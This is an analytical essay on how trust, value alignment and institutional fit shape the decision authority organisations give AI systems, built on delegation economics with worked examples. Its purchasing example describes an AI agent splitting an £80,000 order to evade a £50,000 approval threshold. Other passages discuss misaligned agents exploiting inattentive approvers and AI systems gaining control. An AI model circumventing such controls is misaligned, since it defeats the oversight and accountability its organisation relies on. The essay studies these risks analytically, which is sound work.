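# Whether trust, values and institutional alignment limit how much authority AI systems are given in organisations

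## The claim that authority follows trust, and the terms needed to test it

Now that AI systems can do much of the work of an office, organisations have to settle which decisions these systems may make. A company can ask an AI system for advice, let it place orders or answer customers within set limits, or leave a whole class of decisions to it. How much authority companies and public bodies give AI systems may depend only on how good the systems are, or also on whether the people in charge trust their values and reliability and whether they fit the organisation's own rules and duties.

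In a May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes more from having "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you" than from intelligence. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel had previously defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that his definition had turned intelligence into power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, he argues, the most powerful people do not have the most of it, since physicists do not run the world.

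Patel also distinguishes between individuals and groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. By the same reasoning, an AI system could make a firm strong without holding any authority inside it.

These are illustrations, and they leave room for doubt. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate less with abstract intelligence than with height, but gives no figures. Intelligence could be a strong input to power and still be one of several, and some physicists may simply not want to govern. The essay is also about states and markets more than offices. Carried over to AI in organisations, the argument runs like this:

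1. Organisations choose whom to empower.
2. They choose on trust in values and reliability as well as on ability.
3. AI systems are becoming more able without necessarily becoming more trusted.
4. So ability alone will not bring AI systems authority.

Patel does not explicitly draw that conclusion. He does write that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding does little to make them powerful. But he also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and a firm that runs on AI presumably already lets it make many decisions.

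The rival claim is that ability and competitive pressure are enough to give AI systems authority. If firms that let able systems decide are faster and have lower costs, other firms must follow or shrink, whatever their managers think of the systems' values. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, goes further. The reader argues that the humans who understand physics are usually not the ones who understand people, so somebody has to bring them together. An AI system could understand both, run as thousands of cooperating copies, and gain control in ways that humans could not prevent. Under competitive pressure, organisations would still decide how much authority to give AI systems, though with little real choice, whereas in the reader's scenario they would not decide at all.

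Ability still matters, but it is no longer the obvious limit on how much authority AI systems are given. According to OpenAI's account of its GPT-6 Astra model, AI agents (software that acts by itself) can update customer records, fill in online forms, and install and test software. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% when the research group Epoch AI marked them on its own staff's tasks by the standards it sets for staff. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that their successors still fell short of the standard for an employee.

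### Authority and the ladder of roles

In economics, the principal is the person or body with the right to make a decision, and the agent is whoever receives that right, human or machine. Delegation means giving the agent this right, not just asking its advice. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the principal must also assign responsibility, so that someone is accountable for the outcome.

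One person can have the right to make a decision while another controls it in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right formal authority and the effective control real authority. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. When she knows little about the options, she does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, since an alternative she picked without information might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Overload also gives subordinates real authority, because a manager with too many activities to look into ends up approving many proposals that are not the best ones for her.

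The claim that organisations choose whom to empower holds for formal authority, but real authority can shift without anyone choosing. For example, the head of purchasing at an engineering firm might sign two hundred orders a day, all drafted by an AI system. She has the right to refuse any of them, but if she has no time to read them, the system is in effect doing the purchasing.

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that firms build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Recent scales for AI use terms inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one where the "consultant" is the AI, which speaks when a human calls on it, and another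 where the "consultant" is the user and the AI leads the work. A scale based on who has the right to decide avoids this confusion.

| Role | What the AI system does | In the purchasing office |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends; a person decides | Compares suppliers |
| Draft for approval | Prepares the whole decision, which takes effect when a person signs | Writes the order |
| Act within limits | Decides a set class of cases and passes the rest to a person | Places orders under £5,000 with approved suppliers |
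| Act alone | Decides every case in its area; people watch and can step in | Places all orders; the head of purchasing reads the log |
| Hold the final say | Decides, and nobody in the organisation may overrule it | Orders stand even if the head of purchasing objects |

Delegation begins when a system can act within limits, because its decisions then take effect without human approval. Giving a system the final say is a much larger step than it may appear. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the scale that includes the user as consultant. At its highest level, the user can only observe but keeps an emergency off-switch. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a principal who has delegated a decision cannot overrule the agent. Firms can usually take back the decision rights they give to software.

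Feng and colleagues also argue that, as a matter of engineering, developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its ability, which any argument from ability has to address. They describe how one AI agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same request (to explain the economic effects of generative AI in the United States since 2022) at each of their five levels. At the lowest level the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at the highest the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. The agent's ability is the same throughout. A crude system that runs calculations all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very able one that must consult its user before each action. However, commercial pressure may still push developers to give agents a lot of autonomy.

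The crude calculator has plenty of autonomy but very little reach, which is the range of decisions and actions open to a system. A system that can send payments, write to regulators and change staff records has wide reach even if a person must approve every step. Approval is a weaker safeguard when users stop paying attention, because they then approve things they did not mean to. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved.

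### Trust, and reliance without trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The one who trusts expects the other to do something important, and accepts the exposure whether or not monitoring or control is possible. They keep trust apart from the qualities that earn it, of which they single out three:

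- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A manager may trust an engineer with technical analysis and not with a first call to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the one who trusts, aside from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable. A party committed to profit at any cost has no integrity in this sense, however faithfully it keeps to that principle, unless the other side accepts the principle too.

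Each can be high while the others are low, and a lack of any one of them can undermine trust. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Ability is specific to a domain, so trust usually is too. This naturally leads to context-specific delegation, in which an agent receives a limited class of decisions. Universal delegation, a willingness to hand over any decision, would require much broader trust.

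People disagree about whether software can wish anyone well, but a firm can observe counterparts to both benevolence and integrity. It can check whether a system's choices favour the firm or the vendor that sold the system, and whether the system follows the rules even when breaking them would get the job done sooner. Unreliability can reflect a lack of either ability or integrity. A system that gets one order in twenty wrong lacks ability, while one that works carefully when observed but cuts corners otherwise lacks integrity. A manager might call both systems unreliable and say she trusts neither, but only the second supports the view that something other than ability limits the authority given to AI.

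One of Mollick's trials shows how a doubt about ability can look like a failure of trust. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about forthcoming park and water projects, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and asked permission to start sending public-records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to build a demonstration instead, because he feared that the business would take customers' money and not deliver something of quality in return. He had offered the model something close to acting alone on the ladder, and this decision moved it back to drafting.

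Philosophers also distinguish trust from reliance. Most of them think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry explains. One candidate is the possibility of betrayal. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but feel disappointed rather than betrayed when one breaks. On this view, past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that Mayer and colleagues differ on this point, because their definition of trust applies whether or not monitoring is possible.

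Genuine trust in a machine would mean ascribing goodwill or a sense of obligation to it, whereas reliance only means acting on the odds that it will work. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) uses this contrast to examine what talk of "trusting" AI adds to talk of relying on it. For the question of authority, it is enough to define trust as the principal's willingness to be exposed to what the system decides, and reliance as the act of depending on it. People can depend on a system they trust little or not at all, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes as "reliance without trust".

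An organisation can therefore hand over some decisions without trusting the system. Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate with those they distrust when outside controls would punish deceit or when little is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that a principal can delegate a mathematical proof to an agent she does not trust, because the proof is easy to verify. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it calls for either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Reversibility also matters, since a firm can discard a draft email but cannot take back one it has sent to a customer. Taken literally, the claim that authority requires trust is false for decisions that are easy to check and undo, though it may be true for the rest.

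### Value alignment and institutional alignment

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) defines value alignment in the usual way, as the requirement that an AI system act in accordance with its users' values. This is hardest in cases that nobody specified, so the term here means how closely a system's choices match what its principal wants, including in those cases.

Institutional alignment is the fit between an AI system and an organisation's aims, rules, duties and lines of accountability, which go beyond the combined wants of its users. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another, a definition that *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies to AI. These constraints include formal rules, informal norms and the means of enforcing both. They change the consequences of actions rather than people's preferences,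 as when a good contract penalises betrayal without making anyone more trustworthy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes the firm's problem as getting semi-autonomous agents, both human and algorithmic, to serve the organisation's objectives over narrow self-interest.

Part of that fit is practical. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows it has the authority to make an arrest but may be unable to use it if it cannot tell the other agents or reach the necessary institutional machinery.

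The two kinds of alignment can conflict within a single purchase. Suppose the engineering firm requires three quotes and the finance director's signature for any order above £50,000. A production manager tells an AI agent to get an £80,000 replacement part by Friday. The agent has learned which supplier she prefers and how much she dislikes delay, so it places two £40,000 orders, and the part arrives on Thursday. She is delighted and would have done the same herself. For her, the system's value alignment is close to perfect, but the firm has lost the competing quotes, the finance director's signature and an honest record of what it bought.

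An AI system would probably carry out a split order, because nothing in the request need look dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They write that safety training and system instructions set that range in present AI systems, and that a model complies with any instruction that does not trigger a hard violation.

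An agent that sent the order to the finance director instead would serve the firm but let the manager down. Mayer and colleagues describe the same conflict among people, where a boss with no special attachment to an employee may use what he knows of her mistakes in whatever way most helps the company, even if that harms her. A system that is loyal to either the user or the institution can lose the other's trust. The more the production manager trusts the agent, the less she checks, and the more real authority it has. But the firm grants its right to place orders, and a finance director who finds the two invoices has good reason to take that right away.

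## Economic models of when a decision is handed to someone else

The finance director who finds the two invoices has to decide how much freedom to leave the plant. The people and systems closest to the machines know best what to buy, but their objectives differ somewhat from the firm's. Economists have modelled this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis (1977, 1984). The basic tension, as *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes it, is that an agent with many options can find a better one but can also use that freedom to pursue its own objectives. The agents in these models are mostly people. In many of the models, though, the principal cannot pay the agent to choose differently and can only widen or narrow the choice, which fits software fairly well.

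### Better information against different aims

Suppose a finance director must set next year's stock of a part, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a full warehouse). The right amount depends on demand, and as far as he knows, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. His loss is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The production manager knows more about demand, but she hates running out and always wants b more than the right amount, where b is her bias. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates Holmström's model in this form, without the warehouse example. The manager's ability can be added as the probability q that she learns the right amount. Otherwise, she knows no more than the director.

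If the director decides alone, he does best to order 0.5, and his average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If he delegates to a manager who has learned the right amount, she orders b too much and he loses b². If she has not learned it, she orders 0.5 + b, and he bears the cost of her ignorance as well as her bias, b² + 1/12. On average:

loss from delegating = b² + (1 − q)/12

This is less than 1/12 only if b² is below q/12. The director therefore tolerates a bias of up to 0.144 when q is 0.25, 0.204 when q is 0.5, and 0.289 when q is 1. The manager has to be four times as likely to know the answer before the director will accept twice the bias. If the choice is all or nothing, a manager who wants 0.3 too much does not get the decision, even if he is always right about demand.

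The limit of 0.289 depends on how much the director knows, and a less informed principal should accept more disagreement. If the right amount could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the director's expected loss from deciding alone would be four times as large, and he would accept a bias of up to 0.577 from a perfectly informed manager.

If the director does not know the manager's bias, b, exactly, his expected loss from delegating to a fully informed manager is the average of b², which is large whenever b varies a lot. A manager who is equally likely to want 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little has no bias on average, but delegating to her gives an expected loss of 0.09, the same as delegating to someone who always wants 0.3 too much. In this example, being unsure of the manager's aims can be as good a reason not to delegate as knowing that they are wrong.

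### A ceiling instead of a refusal

The director can also let the manager choose any amount up to a ceiling c. She then orders the amount she wants unless it exceeds the ceiling, which happens when the right amount is above c − b. The best ceiling equals the average right amount in the cases where it binds, because otherwise the director could gain by moving it. In those cases the right amount ranges from c − b to 1, so its average is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b.

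With that ceiling, the manager orders the amount she prefers in a share 1 − 2b of cases, and the director loses b² each time. In the remaining cases the manager orders 1 − b, which adds 2b³/3 to the director's average loss, for a total of b² − 4b³/3. For a fully informed manager with a bias of 0.3, the best ceiling is 0.7. The director's average loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.090 under full delegation and 0.083 if the director decides alone.

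With a ceiling, it is worth giving a fully informed manager some freedom at any bias below 0.5. Without one, the limit was 0.289. A less able manager is also worth some freedom. If the manager with a bias of 0.3 knows the right amount only half the time, the best ceiling drops to about 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.074, which is still better than deciding alone. The same holds for any q above zero, although the gain becomes tiny as q approaches zero. In this example, low ability tightens the ceiling, and only bias can rule out delegation altogether. This supports the claim that authority depends on more than ability, but it also means that distrust should lead to limits more often than to refusal. The purchasing system that may place orders under £5,000 is in the same position as the manager.

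According to Anesi and Seidmann, later theorists proved that no other arrangement serves the principal better in Holmström's model. However, the director needs to know which way the manager leans and roughly how far, and to have some idea of how likely different levels of demand are. Two recent papers, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) and *Random Cap* (2026), drop the assumption that these probabilities are known and look for the best result the principal can guarantee. Both arrive at a ceiling drawn at random, presumably because a fixed one does badly if the right amounts cluster where it binds. The result in *Random Cap* requires the bias to be the same in every state. If the bias varies, the principal may have to randomise a floor as well, and the paper presents its answer as a benchmark more than a universal rule.

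### Authority or advice

The director could also keep the decision and ask the manager what she thinks, but she has a reason to exaggerate and he knows it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in equilibrium, a biased expert reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

With a bias of 0.1, the manager can credibly tell the director only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. If she reports "low", he orders 0.15, and if she reports "high", he orders 0.65. The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because a manager who sees that value wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders, so she gains nothing by lying. The director's average loss is 0.031. If he let her decide, it would be 0.010. Once her bias reaches 0.25, she would always report "high", so her advice is worthless.

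The table gives the director's average loss when the manager always knows the right amount.

| Bias | Decide alone | Take advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

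Full delegation is better than advice here whenever the advice has any value, even though advice looks more cautious. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, established the general result that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for the agent's advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The difference between advice and authority is whether the principal can commit. Anesi and Seidmann point out that delegating with limits is equivalent to taking advice after promising how one will respond to each message. Without such a promise, the director is free to discount what the manager tells him, so she exaggerates.

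Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The likely reason is that an agent who expects a refusal adjusts her proposals to avoid it, so they carry less information. The same loss could occur on the second rung of the ladder, where the AI system drafts and a person signs, but only if the system has something to gain by adjusting its drafts. Organisations tend to overlook this loss and treat approval as a safeguard that takes only the approver's time.

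Delegation's advantage over advice depends on what the expert knows to begin with. Deimen and Szalay (2017), whose paper later appeared in the American Economic Review as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let the expert choose what to learn. An expert with full authority finds out what is best for himself and does it. An expert who has to persuade somebody knows that self-serving advice will have little influence. In some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both sides, and advice then works better than delegation.

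### Initiative, and the price of being overruled

In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the agent has to work for information, but here the effect favours delegation. Let E be the chance that the principal discovers how good the possible projects are, and e the chance that the agent does. When the agent picks his own favourite, the principal receives on average a fraction α of the profit from hers. This α measures how well their aims agree. Her expected profit, as a share of the best she could get and before counting the cost of her own effort, is:

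- E + (1 − E)eα if she keeps the decision
- eα + (1 − e)E if she delegates it

With E and e both at 0.5 and α at 0.8, keeping the decision yields 0.70 and delegating yields 0.65. The difference is Ee(1 − α), because who decides matters only when both know the facts and disagree. But an agent who can't be overruled has more reason to investigate. If the agent's chance of finding the facts, e, rises from a half to two thirds while the principal's, E, stays the same, delegating also yields 0.70. Any further rise in e makes delegation better, even though the agent sometimes picks a project that the principal would have rejected.

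If an AI system searches just as hard when it can be overruled, the principal has no reason to delegate to it in order to make it search harder. Even with people, the agent's effort can be a reason not to delegate. *Delegation and Incentives* (Bester and Krähmer, 2007) models an agent who works to carry out a project after the principal or the agent has chosen it. Taking this effort into account makes the principal less likely to delegate, and she should never do so if the agent cannot be made to bear losses.

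Aghion and Tirole also predict that a principal with many decisions to allocate will give away those that matter little to her and a lot to the agent, and those where the agent's preferred choice is nearly as good for her as her own. Agreement, like ability, varies from one kind of decision to another. They think this fits what companies do. Headquarters traditionally leave manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. They keep long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, where a division manager might ignore the effects on the rest of the firm. The model therefore supports context-specific delegation and gives no reason to expect universal delegation. It also predicts that principals keep the activities they know best from experience, for reasons unrelated to distrust.

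In an intermediate arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop him later at a cost. If reversing a project costs £30,000, she will let a £10,000 mistake stand but step in to stop a £100,000 one. This preserves some of the agent's initiative and resembles the level of autonomy at which an AI system acts alone while people watch. But it only protects the principal against mistakes she can still reverse when she notices them.

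Some principals keep decisions because they like making them. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models people who get a private benefit from deciding and whom no contract can force to delegate, so superiors who know too little may still refuse to delegate. When a firm denies authority to an able AI system, an outsider therefore cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the firm doubts the system's values or a manager enjoys being in charge.

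### Allies, and reasons to choose someone else

The ally principle is the prediction that principals give more discretion to agents whose aims are closer to their own. It holds in the standard example, where the best ceiling is 1 − b, so any reduction in the manager's bias, b, raises the ceiling and gives the manager more discretion. A principal who can choose among equally informed agents will also appoint the least biased one.

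Bias and discretion are smoothly related only if there are infinitely many possible situations. Anesi and Seidmann rework the model with a finite number and find that a small change in bias usually leaves the number of permitted options unchanged. Discretion falls only at certain critical levels of bias, where the principal drops the largest option. They also find that the principal often does best to forbid options in the middle, as when a judge tells a jury unsure about murder not to compromise on manslaughter.

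Banning intermediate choices can stop an agent's bias from affecting the decision. If the plant will need either nothing (0) or a full warehouse (1), the director can permit only those two orders. A manager with a bias of 0.3 wants to order 0.3 when the plant needs nothing, but 0 is closer to 0.3 than 1 is, so she orders nothing. When the plant needs a full warehouse, she orders one. She is as biased as before, but she orders the right amount in both cases. For decisions like this, a principal can give authority to an agent whose values are somewhat off without getting worse decisions.

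A principal may even want an agent who disagrees with her, to commit herself to a position. Suppose a firm would accept £80,000 for an old machine, and the buyer knows it. If the firm hands the sale to an agent known to refuse anything under £95,000, a buyer who values the machine at £100,000 will pay £95,000. Thomas Schelling described the same device in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where a government openly gives authority to a military commander whose motives the enemy knows. Economists call this strategic delegation. Later models apply it to owners who choose managers with different aims from their own to influence rival firms.

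The device works only if the firm cannot take the decision back, since a buyer who expects it to overrule its agent will wait. The firm also loses some sales it would have liked to make, for example when the machine is worth only £90,000 to the buyer. Firms can usually withdraw authority from software, so they would have to show buyers that they had given up that power before an AI negotiator could serve this purpose.

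Delegating to an intermediary is a milder exception. Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best to give control to someone other than the informed agent. Aghion and Tirole suggest that owners may leave painful decisions such as layoffs to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the workers'. This reassures the workers that the owners will not simply impose their own preferences, and the owners lose less control than if the workers decided.

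### Loyal ministers and able ones

In the stock example, greater ability has always helped the director, because q measured only how often the manager knew the answer. But ability can also mean drawing finer distinctions, and more of that kind can hurt him. Suppose a manager with a bias of 0.2 can tell only whether the right amount is above or below a half, and the director permits two orders, 0.25 and 0.75. When the right amount is below a half, she expects it to be 0.25 and, with her bias, wants to order 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so she chooses the order the director would want. His average loss is 0.021. If the manager has the same bias but knows the amount exactly, his best option is to set a ceiling on her orders, and his average loss is 0.029. If he gave her the same two options instead, she would order 0.75 whenever the right amount was above 0.3, and his average loss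 would rise to 0.041.

Anesi and Seidmann prove that such an "amateur" exists for every intermediate level of bias, provided there are at least four possible situations. If the bias is very small, the expert is better, and if it is large enough, the director should delegate to neither. So a government that appoints people who know less is not necessarily trading expertise for loyalty, since it may prefer the less expert of two equally loyal candidates.

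Dictators face a harsher version of this problem. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler who chooses a minister knowing that the minister may betray him. A competent minister governs better but is also better at judging whether a plot would succeed. In a simplified version, suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30% of the time, and a minister gains 10 from a successful betrayal and loses 10 from a failed one. An incompetent minister cannot tell when the ruler is vulnerable, so betrayal is worth 3 − 7 = −4 to him on average and he stays loyal. A competent minister can tell, and betrays the ruler when he is vulnerable. The ruler must therefore weigh better government against a 30% chance of being overthrown. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers in particular will settle for mediocre but loyal ministers.

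One of the two later called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it illustrates events well but is often impractical for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) explains the trade-off differently. In its model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, based partly on how they would fare without the dictator. An able minister who can expect work under the next ruler has less reason to protect the current one.

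Both ministers want to betray the ruler equally, but only the competent one can do so safely. This is hard to reconcile with the view that ability earns authority, or with any simple ally principle, which predicts that people delegate to those who share their preferences. The trade-off between loyalty and competence should be weaker in a company, because a purchasing manager who betrays the firm can steal from it but cannot normally take it over. Courts, auditors and the board make able people safer to employ. A ruler has few such protections, which distorts his choice towards less able ministers.

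### Whether smarter agents cost their principals more

Competence can make a minister dangerous, but in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* the economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that it makes AI systems more dangerous agents in general. He was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and their own influence so effectively that people gradually lose control. Hanson treats this as a prediction about agency losses, meaning what principals lose because they cannot see everything that their agents know and do. In a large literature on these losses, economists have found that the problems get harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when an agent is difficult to replace and when agents can coordinate. But, Hanson writes, "this literature has not found that smarter agents are more problematic,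 all else equal." Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they still find modest losses.

Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch looking for people to run the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and he suspects the child would do better. Those who think AI will be different should have to show why.

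Critics replied that most of these models assume that somebody enforces the contract, which may not hold for a child king. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector took the throne as Richard III. Hanson answered that some of the literature does not assume enforceable contracts, and that a few betrayals do not show that smarter agents are worse on average. The second point is fair, since advisers have also deposed many adult rulers and neither side compared how often child and adult rulers were deposed.

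A further objection seems to me stronger than the historical one.

The usual models also assume that the principal is perfectly rational and knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show what happens when an agent thinks of something the principal never considered. Hanson maintained that models with less rational principals exist and show no huge extra losses, but a reader who checked the papers he linked found that they limited the agent's rationality, or both sides' equally. Hardly anyone has studied whether smarter agents are worse for the principal, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that they are not. Anesi and Seidmann's result is slight evidence that they are, since the principal does better with an amateur than with an equally biased but better-informed agent.

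The losses in the stock example are modest because the director can always refuse to delegate and the manager can do nothing worse than order too many parts. A sensible director therefore never loses more than 1/12 on average. In a new model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues, which extends Egorov and Sonin's work, the agent can try to become the principal. Gehlbach calls this a "peculiar feature" of the model, and most agency models don't have it.

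Enforcement matters most when the agent's aims are far from the principal's. Suppose the director sets the best ceiling for a fully informed manager, but the ceiling sometimes fails and she orders whatever she likes. If her bias is 0.3, the ceiling can fail up to 81% of the time before he would do better to decide alone. At a bias of 0.4 it can fail about 10% of the time, and at 0.45 only about 2%. The firm's £50,000 threshold was a ceiling of this kind, and the AI agent got round it by splitting the order. A more able agent would probably find more ways around such limits, so the director has to judge how often they will fail as well as how biased the agent is to know how much harm its bias will do.

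## Models in which the one receiving the decision is an AI

Once the engineering firm buys an AI system, its finance director can leave a decision to either the AI or the production manager. His choice also affects how hard the manager works. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation. The principal, who looks for good projects herself in the original, now has an AI that looks for her.

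### Why people try less when the AI decides

Suppose the firm needs a new machine. The machine that suits the firm best is worth 1 to the director and 0.5 to the production manager. The manager's favourite is worth 1 to the manager and α to the director, so α measures how closely their aims match. A third machine would be a disaster for both, and buying nothing is worth 0. At first nobody knows which machine is which, so neither will buy one without learning more.

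The AI finds out with probability E = 0.4, at no extra cost, and then picks the machine that is best for the firm. The manager finds out with a probability e that depends on how hard she works, and the work costs her e²/2. The director first gives the decision to one of them, and the manager then chooses her effort. Whichever side lacks the decision reports what it has found, without being able to fake it, and the other side buys. The director's expected payoff is:

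- eα + (1 − e)E if the manager decides
- E + (1 − E)eα if the AI decides

If the manager has authority, she buys her favourite option whenever she identifies it and otherwise follows the AI. If the AI has authority, she gets her favourite only when the AI has found nothing.

When she has authority, she gets 1 if she finds out. If she doesn't, she has a 40% chance of getting the AI's pick, which is worth 0.5 to her, or 0.2 on average. Finding out is therefore worth an extra 0.8, and under the example's assumptions about effort she sets e at 0.8. When the AI decides, her knowledge matters only in the 60% of cases where the AI has found nothing, so e drops to 0.6. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

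The table gives the director's expected payoff for a manager whose aims are close to his and for one whose aims are not.

| | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| AI decides | 0.724 | 0.58 |
| AI decides, if the manager still worked as hard | 0.832 | 0.64 |
| No AI | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The AI is the same in both columns, and it finds the right machine only half as often as a manager in charge does. In the second column, it gets the decision because the director trusts the manager less.

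If the manager's effort never changed, the director should give the AI the decision in both columns. His gain would be Ee(1 − α), the same expression as in Aghion and Tirole's model, so the only reason to leave the decision with the manager is the effect on her effort. When α is 0.9, the director gains 0.032 from having the AI overrule the manager and loses 0.108 because she works less. When α is 0.5, he gains 0.16 and loses 0.06. The gain and the loss are equal when α is about 0.73.

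A more reliable AI could also receive the decision, and it needs to be less reliable when the director trusts the manager less. It would have to find the right machine about 88% of the time for an α of 0.9, 67% for 0.8, and only 25% for 0.7.

With a trustworthy manager, the firm does best without AI, because a manager who has no AI to rely on makes sure of the answer herself. The simple cost formula exaggerates this effect by letting her reach certainty. But Dell'Acqua reports something similar from a study of recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which suggests that the best joint performance from people and AI may require a lower-quality AI.

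People can also keep formal authority over a decision but stop using it, which leaves the real authority with an AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If the effort of working it out matters as much to her as ten percentage points of accuracy, the model implies that she will accept the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time, even if she would be right 94% of the time herself.

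### An AI with a bias of its own

In the basic model, the AI has the same aims as the director, and only the human manager's aims can differ from them. Giving the AI authority is therefore much like the director keeping the decision himself, as the principal can in Aghion and Tirole's version. The basic model supports the view that authority depends on alignment as well as ability, but the alignment in doubt is the manager's.

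Athey and colleagues then extend the model to a biased AI. When this AI makes a recommendation, it picks the director's best machine only with probability µ, and otherwise picks one that is worth less to both him and the manager. If µ and α are both 0.5 and the bad picks are worth nothing to anyone, the director's payoff from letting the AI decide falls from 0.58 to 0.38, while his payoff from letting the manager decide barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.47, so he gives the decision back to the manager. To keep it, the AI would have to pick the right machine in about 72% of its recommendations.

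Here, bias limits the AI's authority more than lack of ability does. A weaker but unbiased AI that finds the right machine 20% of the time and otherwise recommends nothing makes as many good recommendations as the biased one. If the manager decides, the director gets 0.47 with either AI. If the AI decides, he gets 0.52 with the weaker one and 0.38 with the biased one, so only the weaker one should have authority. When the weaker AI has nothing to recommend, the manager's proposal goes through, whereas the biased AI blocks her proposal with a bad choice of its own. She also works harder alongside the weaker AI, because it leaves more decisions open to her.

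However, µ does not distinguish wrong aims from honest mistakes that the AI fails to notice. Athey and colleagues describe the AI as learning the payoffs "imperfectly", which could mean either. The director has the same reason to withhold authority in both cases, but he would need a different remedy for each.

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who should decide and whether the firm wants the AI to be as good as possible:

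- **Replacement AI** makes the decisions, and the firm wants it to be better still.
- **Augmentation AI** is also worth improving, but people decide, as when a system ranks loan applications and leaves the lending to staff.
- **Unreliable AI** makes the decisions, but the firm keeps it below what is technically possible so that staff stay alert for the cases it misses.
- **Antagonistic AI** leaves the decisions to people and makes recommendations they dislike, which they work harder to avoid.

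The biased AI in the example is antagonistic if the manager is trustworthy. When α is 0.9 and the manager decides, the director gets 0.83 with the biased AI and 0.80 with the unbiased one, because the manager works harder to avoid the biased AI's bad picks.

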